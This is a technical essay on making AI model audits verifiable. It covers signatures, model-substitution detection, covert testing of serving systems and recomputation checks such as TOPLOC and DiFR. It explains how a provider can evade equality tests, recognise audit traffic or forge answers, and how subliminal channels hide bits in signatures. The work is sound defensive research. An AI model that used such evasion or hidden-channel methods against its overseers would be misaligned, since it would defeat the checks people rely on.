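With threshold signing, the auditor and the developer can share a key so that neither can sign alone. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, uses points on an elliptic curve, which computers can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Given a fixed point $G$ and a whole number $a$, anyone can quickly compute $aG$, but no known method lets an ordinary computer feasibly recover $a$ from $aG$.

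Let the auditor hold the secret number $a$ and the developer hold $d$. Their joint public key is $P = aG + dG$. To sign a message $m$, they choose fresh random numbers $r_a$ and $r_d$ and compute

$$R = r_aG + r_dG, \qquad e = H(R \,\|\, P \,\|\, m)$$

The auditor contributes $s_a = r_a + ea$ and the developer contributes $s_d = r_d + ed$. The signature is $R$ together with $s = s_a + s_d$, and anyone can check that

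$$sG = R + eP$$

The result looks like an ordinary signature, and nobody ever holds the complete private key $a + d$. Real protocols, such as FROST (RFC 9591), add steps that stop either side from choosing its numbers after seeing the other's.

A joint signature gives the developer a veto. If it covered the score, the developer could block a result of 94.0% by refusing to sign. The two sides should therefore sign the closing statement before anyone grades the answers, and the auditor alone should then sign the score. If the developer refuses to sign the closing statement, the auditor can publish the statement and note the refusal.

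When two parties must both sign, two ordinary signatures on the same document can replace a threshold signature. Together they take 128 bytes instead of 64, but they show who signed and work with any signature algorithm. Threshold signing is more useful inside the auditor's organisation. If three staff members each hold a share of the report key and any two can sign, one dishonest employee can't forge a report alone, and if one share is lost, the other two holders can still sign.

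### How much space the signatures take

Existing US standards already cover both conventional signatures and schemes meant to resist quantum computers, and NIST, the US standards agency, says that any newly selected scheme would be an addition to them. Three of the standard schemes give an idea of the range:

| Scheme | Public key | One signature | 1,000 signatures | Designed to resist quantum computers |
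|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 kB | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 2.4 MB | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 7.9 MB | Yes |

An ML-DSA-44 signature would be longer than the phishing email in case 417, which fits in nine 256-byte blocks, but an auditor can easily store 2.4 MB of signatures. Size is a bigger problem for a developer that signs every answer. Signing a billion answers a day would produce 2.4 terabytes of ML-DSA-44 signatures daily, compared with 64 gigabytes for Ed25519.

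A Merkle tree removes most of the overhead. The developer's server can put all 1,000 response records in a tree and sign only the root, which takes 2,420 bytes with ML-DSA-44. Each record that has to be verified on its own also needs a 320-byte inclusion proof, or 320 kB for all 1,000. But the server can't sign the root until the run ends, so a gateway could alter answers in the meantime without the runner noticing. The developer can avoid this by signing each answer immediately with Ed25519 and adding one ML-DSA-44 signature over the root at the end. These signatures take about 66 kB in total.

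### Reports that must stay checkable for decades

A large enough quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from its public key. Nobody is known to have built one, but audit records may be needed long after they are signed. The retention period in the Illinois law extends past the model's deployment, and a lawsuit over harm from a model could come even later. An attacker in 2045 might recover the auditor's 2026 key and sign a false report with a 2026 date, and readers couldn't use the signature to tell it from the real report.

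A timestamp from 2026 would help only if its own signature was still secure. Hash functions should be less vulnerable, since a quantum computer would still need around $2^{128}$ steps to find an input with a given SHA-256 digest. An archive can therefore get a new, quantum-resistant timestamp over the report, its signature and the old timestamp, as long as it does so before the old algorithms are broken. The auditor may have closed by then, and others may forget to do it. Adding a quantum-resistant signature now takes a few kilobytes.

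Newer schemes have had less scrutiny, and confidence in one can drop quickly. In May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK, a quantum-resistant scheme with compact keys and fast signing. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK.

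HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The private key is a matrix $B$ that describes a grid, and the public key is $Q = B^*B$, where $B^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $B$. The public key gives the lengths and angles in the grid but not its orientation. Van Gent and Pulles had already shown that anyone who found a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could recover the private key by searching about half as many dimensions, but they didn't know how to find such a symmetry from the public key.

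*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis) provides the missing step. HAWK builds its numbers from powers of a complex number $\zeta$. The operation $\tau$ replaces $\zeta$ with $-\zeta$. The matrix $V = B^{-1}\tau(B)$ gives the required symmetry, and it is one of the shortest vectors in a second lattice that anyone can compute from $Q$. An attacker can therefore search for $V$ without knowing $B$ and then use it to build a working signing key. The search time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving them makes the search much faster.

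The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target, from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations. The released program is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack is still impractical against the versions meant for real use. Straznickas and Weis estimate that it takes $2^{108}$ basic logic operations for HAWK-512, down from $2^{150}$, and $2^{182}$ for HAWK-1024, down from $2^{288}$. The exponents for these two versions fell by 28% and 37%, although Anthropic describes the attack as cutting the key strength in half. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK as a candidate on 29 July, because the larger keys needed to restore its security would have made it uncompetitive.

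The search took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in lattices. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) makes the result look less sudden. Van Gent thinks the earlier work was missing only one modest step, and a human reached similar results later the same week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four previous attacks had also come very close.

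Nobody had deployed HAWK, and Anthropic says the attack doesn't apply to other NIST candidates or to lattice cryptography in general. The attack is therefore weak evidence against ML-DSA, which relies on different lattice problems. It is better evidence that AI can make testing new schemes faster and cheaper, so auditors should avoid candidates still under review. Software bugs are a more immediate danger than new mathematical attacks. The same model had earlier found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, caused by mistakes in implementing the algorithms.

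An auditor that wants to rely on as little new mathematics as possible can sign its final report with SLH-DSA. Its security depends only on hash functions, which the audit's Merkle trees and hash chains already require. SLH-DSA signatures are too large to attach to every answer, but the report needs only one.

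## What a valid signature leaves unproven when the developer runs the server

Key management rules prevent others from signing as the developer, but they don't limit what the developer itself signs. Even if the developer keeps its endpoint key in a hardware module, logs it properly and never loses it, a signed test answer can still come from the wrong model.

Let $M$ be the committed model, $c_M$ its commitment, $x$ the request and $y$ the answer. The hospital chain wants to know that $M$ produced $y$ when it received $x$. It can only check that

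$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,\ (c_M, x, y),\ \sigma) = \text{yes}$$

The signing algorithm accepts any string, without running $M$ or comparing $y$ with anything. The developer can therefore pick a different answer $y'$, compute $\sigma' = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, (c_M, x, y'))$, and get a record that passes the same check. Even the commitment 91bb...a06f in the record is only text that the server copied in. Because case 417 ran at temperature 1.0, the model could have given many different answers, so an invented refusal wouldn't look suspicious.

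A valid signature proves that the developer stands behind an answer, but not that the named model produced it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates verifying that a model's outputs "were generated as claimed" from verifying evaluation results. A developer's signature does neither. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits and the verification of model properties among the field's open problems.

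### What attribution is worth

Attribution still has practical value. If the developer answered case 417 with another model, it has signed a false statement about a product it was trying to sell. In a contract dispute, the hospital chain doesn't have to prove where the answer came from, and the developer can't plausibly blame the gateway or accuse the auditor of inventing it. A court could also order the developer to open its commitment and hand over the model for a rerun.

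Signed answers also help whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer leaks a configuration file that sent run r-5520 to a more cautious model. The file would contradict 1,000 records that the developer signed, so the developer couldn't reply that it never claimed otherwise. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification and consider them relatively simple and ready to use. They can't say how effective the programmes would be, because that depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. If two engineers can arrange a substitution, it may stay secret for years.

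### How a result can mislead when every signature is valid

A developer who cheats would want a cautious model for an audit of refusals, a weak one for a test of dangerous skills and a strong one for a benchmark. The table uses the audit of refusals as its example.

| What the developer does | What the signed record for case 417 contains | Is the record false? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a more cautious model | The name and commitment of model-3.2 | Yes |
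| Adds a hidden instruction, or gives the model more computing time than customers get | The agreed temperature and length limit | Only if the commitment covers the developer's own instructions and computing limits |
| Lets a filter or an employee rewrite the answer | The digest of the rewritten answer | Only if the commitment covers filters and rules out edits |
| Generates several answers and returns the best one | The digest of the chosen answer | No |
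| Changes the model in December | An accurate account of October | No |

A developer who chooses among several answers on the server gets the same effect as dishonest retries at the auditor's end, but is harder to catch. The sequence numbers count requests, so they show no gap when the model writes three answers to one request.

Some of these practices have innocent explanations. A busy service may switch to a compressed version of a model, and a safety filter that protects every customer is part of the product. The audit result is misleading when the developer treats the auditor differently from the people who will rely on the report.

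The auditor can make half-truths harder by having the developer sign a more specific closing statement. The statement could add that each answer was the only one the model generated for that request, that no instruction, filter or person outside the committed list affected it, and that ordinary customers had the same configuration that week. A dishonest developer could still sign this, but it would be telling a specific lie instead of leaving something out, and the employees who prepare the statement would know it was false.

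### Changes after the audit

An audit can go out of date without anyone lying. Suppose the developer retrains model-3.2 in December, or loosens a filter because customers complain about needless refusals, and keeps the name. The hospital chain then buys the model in January based on its October score. Every signature in the audit still verifies and every record is accurate, but the score was measured before the change.

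The report should therefore attach its score to the commitment, not to the product name, and give the score an expiry date. The purchase contract can require the developer to log a new commitment before it serves a changed model, including changes to instructions and filters. If the developer signs answers for all its customers, the chain can compare the commitment in its own records with the one in the report. This would reveal a change that the developer recorded honestly, but a dishonest developer could keep copying the old commitment into new records, so the chain also needs occasional retests. A retest with 300 fresh cases would usually reveal a fall from 94% to 88%, but would usually miss a fall of one or two percentage points.

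### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

In April 2025, readers attributed one model version's score to another version. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On 5 April, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417 but credited it to "an experimental chat version", which ranked second.

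Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often marginal, so the fall may sound worse than it was.

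Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. She described the entry as a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. The report found no explicit rule against what Meta did, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that Meta had correctly labelled the entry "Experimental". LMArena promised to update its policies to prevent such confusion, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

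Meta was also accused, more seriously, of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this outright and said the uneven quality users saw came from software that still needed adjusting. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known this first-hand. The public record establishes that the ranked model differed from the released one, but not that Meta trained on the tests.

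If Meta had signed every answer, the signatures would have been valid and the model name in the records would have been true. The misunderstanding arose in how the headline presented the records. A commitment to the weights would have exposed it, because anyone could have hashed the downloaded files and found that the hash didn't match the commitment. Buyers of a closed model can't make this check because they can't download its weights.

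Developers can also benefit from testing many versions and publishing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena let a few preferred companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The researchers also entered their own variants on the live site and found that submitting several can bring an advantage even when the models are identical. The leaderboard's statistical method assumes that nobody picks entries by their scores. An audit can meet that assumption by making the developer commit to one model before the run and by logging every run.

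### When a signature marks the test

The people who voted on Llama 4 at least saw the same model that LMArena ranked. A developer that can tell tests from ordinary traffic could give the auditor one model and everyone else another. Several of the safeguards in earlier sections make tests easier to recognize, because ordinary customers don't sign their requests, ask for signed answers or attach a nonce. The auditor's account name and network address also identify it.

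Volkswagen used much weaker clues to detect when its cars were being tested. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused it of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that turned on full emission controls only during official tests. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, the car runs on rollers and nobody steers. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

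Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 models without an explanation. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

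The laboratory instruments correctly measured the cars' exhaust, and if the laboratory had signed every reading, every signature would have verified. The cars' software had to infer that a test was under way, but an AI developer's front end can identify the auditor from the account key sent with each request.

### Testing as an ordinary customer

The road tests suggest a remedy, which is to send some test cases as ordinary traffic and prove afterwards that they were part of the audit:

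1. The auditor signs the suite and splits its cases at random into an open batch and a covert one. It writes down which accounts will send the covert cases and when, and publishes a salted commitment to this plan.
2. It sends the covert cases from normal customer accounts, at the normal price, over several weeks and among everyday requests.
3. It reveals the plan and the salts. Relying parties can check that the auditor didn't choose the cases after seeing the answers, and the developer can look up the requests in its own logs.

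The auditor has to log its commitment before it sends any test requests. Otherwise, it could send thousands of requests, keep the worst answers and call them a test. The public log entry shouldn't name the developer, because the developer could then see that a covert test was coming. An auditor that publishes a similar-looking entry every week, whether or not it has a test planned, reveals even less.

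If both batches contain 1,000 cases and the model refuses 94% of the open ones but 91% of the covert ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred audits. The auditor would have good evidence of different treatment, but not of its cause. The auditor would need about 9,500 cases in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap, such as 94% against 93%.

The covert batch also needs evidence that the answers are genuine. If the developer signs answers only on request, asking for a signature could reveal the auditor, who can use TLSNotary instead. It would be better for the developer to sign every answer for every customer, with each customer's software sending its own random nonce. The nonces $N_j$ that the auditor derives from its timestamp would then look like any other customer's until the auditor revealed the secret used to derive them.

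The auditor gives up having the server number the answers, because nothing identifies the requests to the server as a single run. If the auditor leaves out answer 300, others will see that the nonce $N_{300}$ is missing, but they may have to accept the explanation that the connection failed. The developer can search its logs for that nonce and produce the answer, which it will do if the answer was a refusal.

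### Where covert testing stops working

Covert accounts hide the auditor's identity, but a request like case 417 looks suspicious whoever sends it. If the developer handles every such request cautiously, the audit still measures the behaviour that customers get. The test fails only if the server, or the model itself, can distinguish the auditor's cases from real requests of the same kind. Stock phrases and invented company names could be enough to identify them. The auditor can make its cases harder to distinguish by modelling them on real misuse.

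The developer may also suspend an account that keeps asking for phishing emails. To avoid this, the auditor would need to spread the cases across many accounts, which is harder on services that check their customers' identities. The audit contract should therefore give advance permission for covert testing without specifying dates. Auditors that work without a contract risk breaking the service's terms.

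Before a model is public, it has no ordinary traffic in which an auditor could hide test cases. The developer knows everyone who has access, and outside testers may have the model for only a few days, as SecureBio did with Astra. Evaluators who work inside the company could send test cases through the tools employees use every day, if enough employees already use the model. Otherwise, the auditor can run the open test before release and the covert one afterwards. The hospital chain can wait for the second result, but a regulator that has to decide whether the release is safe can't. A gap between the results could also come from a change the developer made in the meantime.

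### Sensors for a nuclear test ban

Engineers working on arms control faced a similar problem during the Cold War. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted seismic sensors on the other's territory. The inspected state, or host, would control the land around the sensor and the line that carried its data. The other state, the monitor, needed to know that the host hadn't changed the readings, while the host needed to know that the sensor was sending only seismic data.

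Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. Encrypting the data would have protected the monitor, but it would have alarmed the host. With a shared secret key, a host that could read the messages could also forge them. The monitor could instead hand over each key after the message had gone out, but the host would have to trust the monitor until then. Public-key cryptography removed this difficulty. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that the host can hold the decryption key from the start and read each message before forwarding it, but can't create a message that the monitor would accept.

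That left the monitor able to forge evidence against the host. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons solved this by combining two or more authentication channels. Each party contributed one and had to trust only its own. Only all the parties together could produce an undetectable forgery, and outside arbiters could check the data. An auditor and a developer that both sign the closing statement get much the same protection.

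Simmons assumed that a data acquisition system existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data. For the seismic sensors, engineers could justify this by putting the instrument and its key in a sealed package that would detect tampering, so a valid signature meant that the reading came from the instrument. An AI auditor can't make the same assumption, because the developer builds and owns the whole machine, including the key. The developer can open the machine at any time and sign whatever output it likes.

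Auditors could get closer to Simmons's starting point by using hardware that is supposed to stop its owner from misusing the key (see "Signing from inside attested hardware"). In the other two approaches, auditors look for evidence about the computation itself (see "Checking which model answered by statistical tests and recomputation" and "Proving that a committed model produced the output").

### Hidden messages in signatures

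If an auditor installs a signing device in the developer's data centre, the developer will worry about what the device sends out. The developer can read every message and still miss one hidden in the signature itself, using what Simmons called a subliminal channel.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of subliminal channels to a plan the United States considered in 1978. The plan would have shown the Soviet Union how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without revealing which ones. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States couldn't forge. A Soviet device that hid a silo's location in its signatures would have defeated the plan and could have helped with a first strike. *The Newton Channel* (Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues) reports that an early design for treaty equipment had this weakness.

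The ElGamal signature scheme shows how the channel works. It uses a public prime $p$ and a public number $g$. The signer has a secret key $u$ and publishes $g^u \bmod p$. To sign a message $m$, it picks a random number $r$, computes $a = g^r \bmod p$, and solves the following equation for $b$:

$$m = ua + rb \pmod{p-1}$$

The signature is the pair $(a, b)$. Normally the signer throws $r$ away. But it can use a secret message as $r$, and an accomplice who knows $u$ can recover it:

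$$r = b^{-1}(m - ua) \pmod{p-1}$$

The host sees the expected message and a valid signature, and has no practical way to tell that $r$ wasn't random.

The device can also send a few bits to an accomplice who doesn't have the key. It tries random numbers until the last ten bits of $a$ match the message. Anderson and colleagues calculate that this takes about 1,000 attempts. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, so a single signature could have identified any one of the 1,000 silos.

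At ten bits per signature, the device could leak 1,250 bytes over an audit with 1,000 signed answers, and a 32-byte encryption key in just 26 answers. If the auditor also knew the device's signing key, each Ed25519 signature could carry about 31 bytes, or 31 kilobytes in all. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the developer's keys are at much greater risk than its model. Ed25519 prescribes how to compute the random-looking number, but someone with only the public key can't check that the device followed the rule. The developer can rule out messages hidden in signatures by insisting on a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, such as RSA with fixed padding. It would still have to watch for signals elsewhere, such as in the timing of the device's replies.

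## Checking which model answered by statistical tests and recomputation

A signature doesn't show which model produced an answer, but the answers are evidence because models differ in what they tend to produce. An auditor with only API access can collect many answers and compare them statistically with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Someone who holds the model's weights can run a stronger check by rerunning individual requests.

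### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) framed the first approach as a two-sample test. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the suspect API and the reference copy, with the same settings, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

To measure how far apart the sets are, Gao and colleagues take two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt and count the positions at which they agree. With $k(y, y')$ as that count, $P$ as the reference and $Q$ as the API, the distance is

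$$\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour in one word. The reference copy answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.58, two API answers with probability 0.50, and a reference answer and an API answer with probability 0.50. The distance is therefore $0.58 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.08$.

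Two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance. The auditor can allow for this by shuffling the two sets together, splitting them at random and measuring the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the API and the reference differ.

This test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of simulated trials, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test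 can't show why an endpoint differs, so the cause could be a cheaper model, a watermark or a badly implemented setting.

### Which substitutions escape

A provider that expects the test can evade it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest provider. For smaller models, the test usually failed to detect the substitution even when the 8-bit version supplied every answer.

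Other methods that use only the text did no better against quantization. Classifiers that can tell different models apart about 98% of the time scored around 50%, the same as guessing, at separating a model from its quantized version. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because the provider can use a hidden instruction to make it give another one.

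Cai and colleagues got the clearest signal from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. These can reveal even quantization, but a provider can stop returning them. In March 2025, Anthropic's API and Amazon's Bedrock service didn't offer them.

Light quantization may matter little to the hospital chain if it hardly changes how often the model refuses. Partial substitution is a bigger problem because the developer in the running example needs to change only ten answers in 1,000, far below the 20% at which the test already failed.

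Newer tests mostly target resellers that charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the frequencies work as a fingerprint. With five such questions and 250 requests in total, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. The estimated cost was less than five cents per audit for each of the four models they priced. The test can also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute, though Miao and colleagues have tested this only in simulations that assume a constant share. For some models, small configuration changes made the test report a substitution when there was none.

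*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With only 16 comparisons, however, a test with a 17% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for partial substitution, in which a provider answers only some requests with a different model. An honest change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model leaves a few answers that look very unlikely under the claimed model, and the test looks for those few. Its developers report success at low substitution rates with a small number of requests, but the method still needs independent testing against a provider that tries to evade it.

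None of these tests can certify that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, warns that a passing result applies only to the answers sampled.

### The missing reference copy

All these tests need a reference to compare with. Miao and colleagues use the developer's official API, as does *KBF*. Gao and colleagues used Meta's published weights, and suggest using earlier answers from the same API to detect changes over time. Checking log probabilities requires the weights. Calculating how unlikely an answer is under the claimed model, as *API-TAIL* does, normally requires them too.

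An auditor can therefore check a gateway or cloud reseller against the developer's official API. This doesn't work for checking the developer of a closed model, because the official API is what the auditor is testing and nobody outside the company has the weights.

The auditor can still compare the answers its known account receives with those its covert accounts receive. A fingerprint test could reveal a complete swap of models with a few hundred requests, far fewer than a comparison of refusal rates needs to detect a small gap. But a developer could answer questions about colours with the normal model and send only requests like case 417 to a more cautious one, so the auditor should also compare answers to realistic requests on the subject of the audit.

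### Why a rerun gives different tokens

If a regulator or another trusted party holds the committed weights, it can rerun the auditor's requests and compare the results. Checking for an exact match fails even when everyone is honest, because the same request with the same settings can produce a different answer.

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101. The order in a real system depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of customers' requests the server processes together. Some models also send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. An expert can reach its capacity, so other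 customers' requests can change which experts a token goes to.

These differences are usually tiny. But when two possible next tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide between them, and everything after that token may change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and produced 80 different answers. Special software can remove the variation when both sides use identical hardware and programs, but large services often use several kinds of chip.

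The checker can avoid most of the problem by feeding the request and the developer's complete answer into the model and looking at what the model would have chosen at each position. Because the checker doesn't generate its own answer, an early difference can't throw off the rest of the comparison. The model can also process all the positions at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating them one by one.

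### TOPLOC and DiFR

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its next token. An ordinary hash of them would not work because the smallest rounding difference would change it. Large activations are much less sensitive to rounding than small ones, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens, and packs their positions and values into a 258-byte record.

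The checker recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in size by more than small rounding errors would explain. The main experiments used a pass mark of 38 mismatches. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28, runs with a hidden instruction at least 67, and runs with the wrong model at least 125. Ong and colleagues expect small edits to a prompt and slight retraining to be much harder to detect. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions was also small in their early tests.

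DiFR has two versions. Activation-DiFR compresses the activations with a random projection that both sides know, and measures how far apart the results are. Token-DiFR needs only the answer and the random seed, the number from which the software derives all its random choices. To pick a token, many systems add noise $g_i$ from the seed to the model's score $\ell_i$ for each candidate and take the highest total:

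$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The checker computes the same totals, finds its own winner $\hat{t}$, and measures how far behind the developer's token $t^*$ is:

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

Suppose the developer's answer to case 417 begins "I can't help". After "I can't", the checker computes totals of 5.33 for "assist" and 5.31 for "help". The gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding. If the developer's token had a total of 1.20 instead, the gap would be 4.13, which rounding rarely explains. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens. When the developer is honest, over 98% of tokens match exactly.

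Karvonen and colleagues measure success by AUC, the probability that a batch from an altered model looks more suspicious than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, and Activation-DiFR did so with two tokens. Those figures include thresholds at any false alarm rate. When the researchers counted only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms, the AUC on the hardest of the three models tested fell to 0.977 for Token-DiFR and 0.985 for Activation-DiFR. Token-DiFR then needed 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000, and Activation-DiFR needed four. Subtler changes needed more text. With the standard scoring, Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 on that model when the honest answers came from a mixture of chips.

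### Forged answers and the choice of seed

Activation records show that the committed model processed a text, but not that it wrote it. This is a serious gap in an audit, because the developer could write a refusal to case 417 by hand, run the committed model over that text and record the activations. They would match the checker's, because the checker also runs the model over the finished text. The developer could also have a cheaper model write the answer, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge.

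Token-DiFR closes most of this gap because a fixed seed almost completely determines the committed model's answer. A handwritten refusal would contain tokens that the model wouldn't have generated with that seed. If the developer chose the seed, it could try several until the model refused case 417, and that refusal would pass. The auditor can prevent this by having both sides derive the seed from the nonce in the auditor's request.

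The developer then has to accept a seed with each request and explain how its software turns seeds into noise. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested their method with speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. The method should extend to it, but the server would have to record how it chose each token.

TOPLOC and DiFR both require the weights, so an outside auditor can use them without the developer's help only on open models. For a closed model, the developer has to either trust someone with a copy, such as a government institute, or allow a rerun on a guarded machine on its own premises. A later section covers zero-knowledge proofs, which avoid sharing the weights. Before the rerun, the checker must hash the weights and compare the result with the developer's commitment. Otherwise, a developer that had secretly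 substituted a more cautious model during the audit could hand over that same model for the rerun.

A developer can also check its own servers, and Anthropic has committed to a prototype that ties outputs to specific weights, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### How many answers to recheck

The arithmetic is the same as for spot-checking the test suite. If a developer substituted 5% of its answers at random, rechecking 60 answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one substitute. If the developer changed only ten answers in 1,000, the checker would need to rerun about 260 for the same chance.

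These figures assume that the checker recognises every substitute. If it recognises only 80% of them, the chance of catching the 5% cheat with 60 checks falls to about 91%. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate, 60 checks on an honest developer have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A single failed check should therefore lead to a closer look, such as a second rerun on the developer's type of chip.

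A provider's answers can differ from the reference for innocent reasons. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to test five companies' versions of a small Llama model, with randomness switched off so that they didn't need a seed. Groq's answers were close to the reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' answers differed more, but two of those companies used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference.

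The checker must choose its sample only after the developer has committed to every answer. If the developer knew the 60 cases in advance, it could answer those with the committed model and fake the other 940. If it learned them afterwards but could still edit its records, it could rerun those 60 on the committed model and replace the fakes. In an audit, the signed response records already commit the developer to its answers, as long as they include the activation records. For customer traffic, the developer could publish the root of a Merkle tree over a day's records, and both sides could then contribute to the random number that selects the sample.

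*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used the same principle to train a model on computers its organisers didn't have to trust. The computers' owners didn't know which outputs the project would check, and they lost rewards if a check failed, so they had a reason to be honest every time.

A single audit hardly needs sampling, because a trusted party that has the weights running can recheck every answer. Even if all 1,000 answers were 500 tokens long, they would total half a million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. Sampling is for customer traffic, which is too large to recheck in full.

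### Recording traffic at the data centre's edge

When checking customer traffic, the sampler has to rely on the developer's list of answers, and the developer could leave the substituted ones out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would prevent this by placing a recording device on every data cable between the computing cluster and the outside world. In one possible layout, a request from the hospital chain would go through these steps:

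1. The request arrives encrypted, and the developer's gateway decrypts it.
2. On its way to the machines that run the model, it passes through the device, which hashes it. The answer passes through the device on the way out.
3. The device sends only the hashes to the auditor. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of the same signal, so it can check that nothing else is leaking out.
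4. The developer stores the readable text.
5. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random. The developer has to supply the matching text to a secure facility, which can rerun the requests and report only what both sides agreed to disclose.

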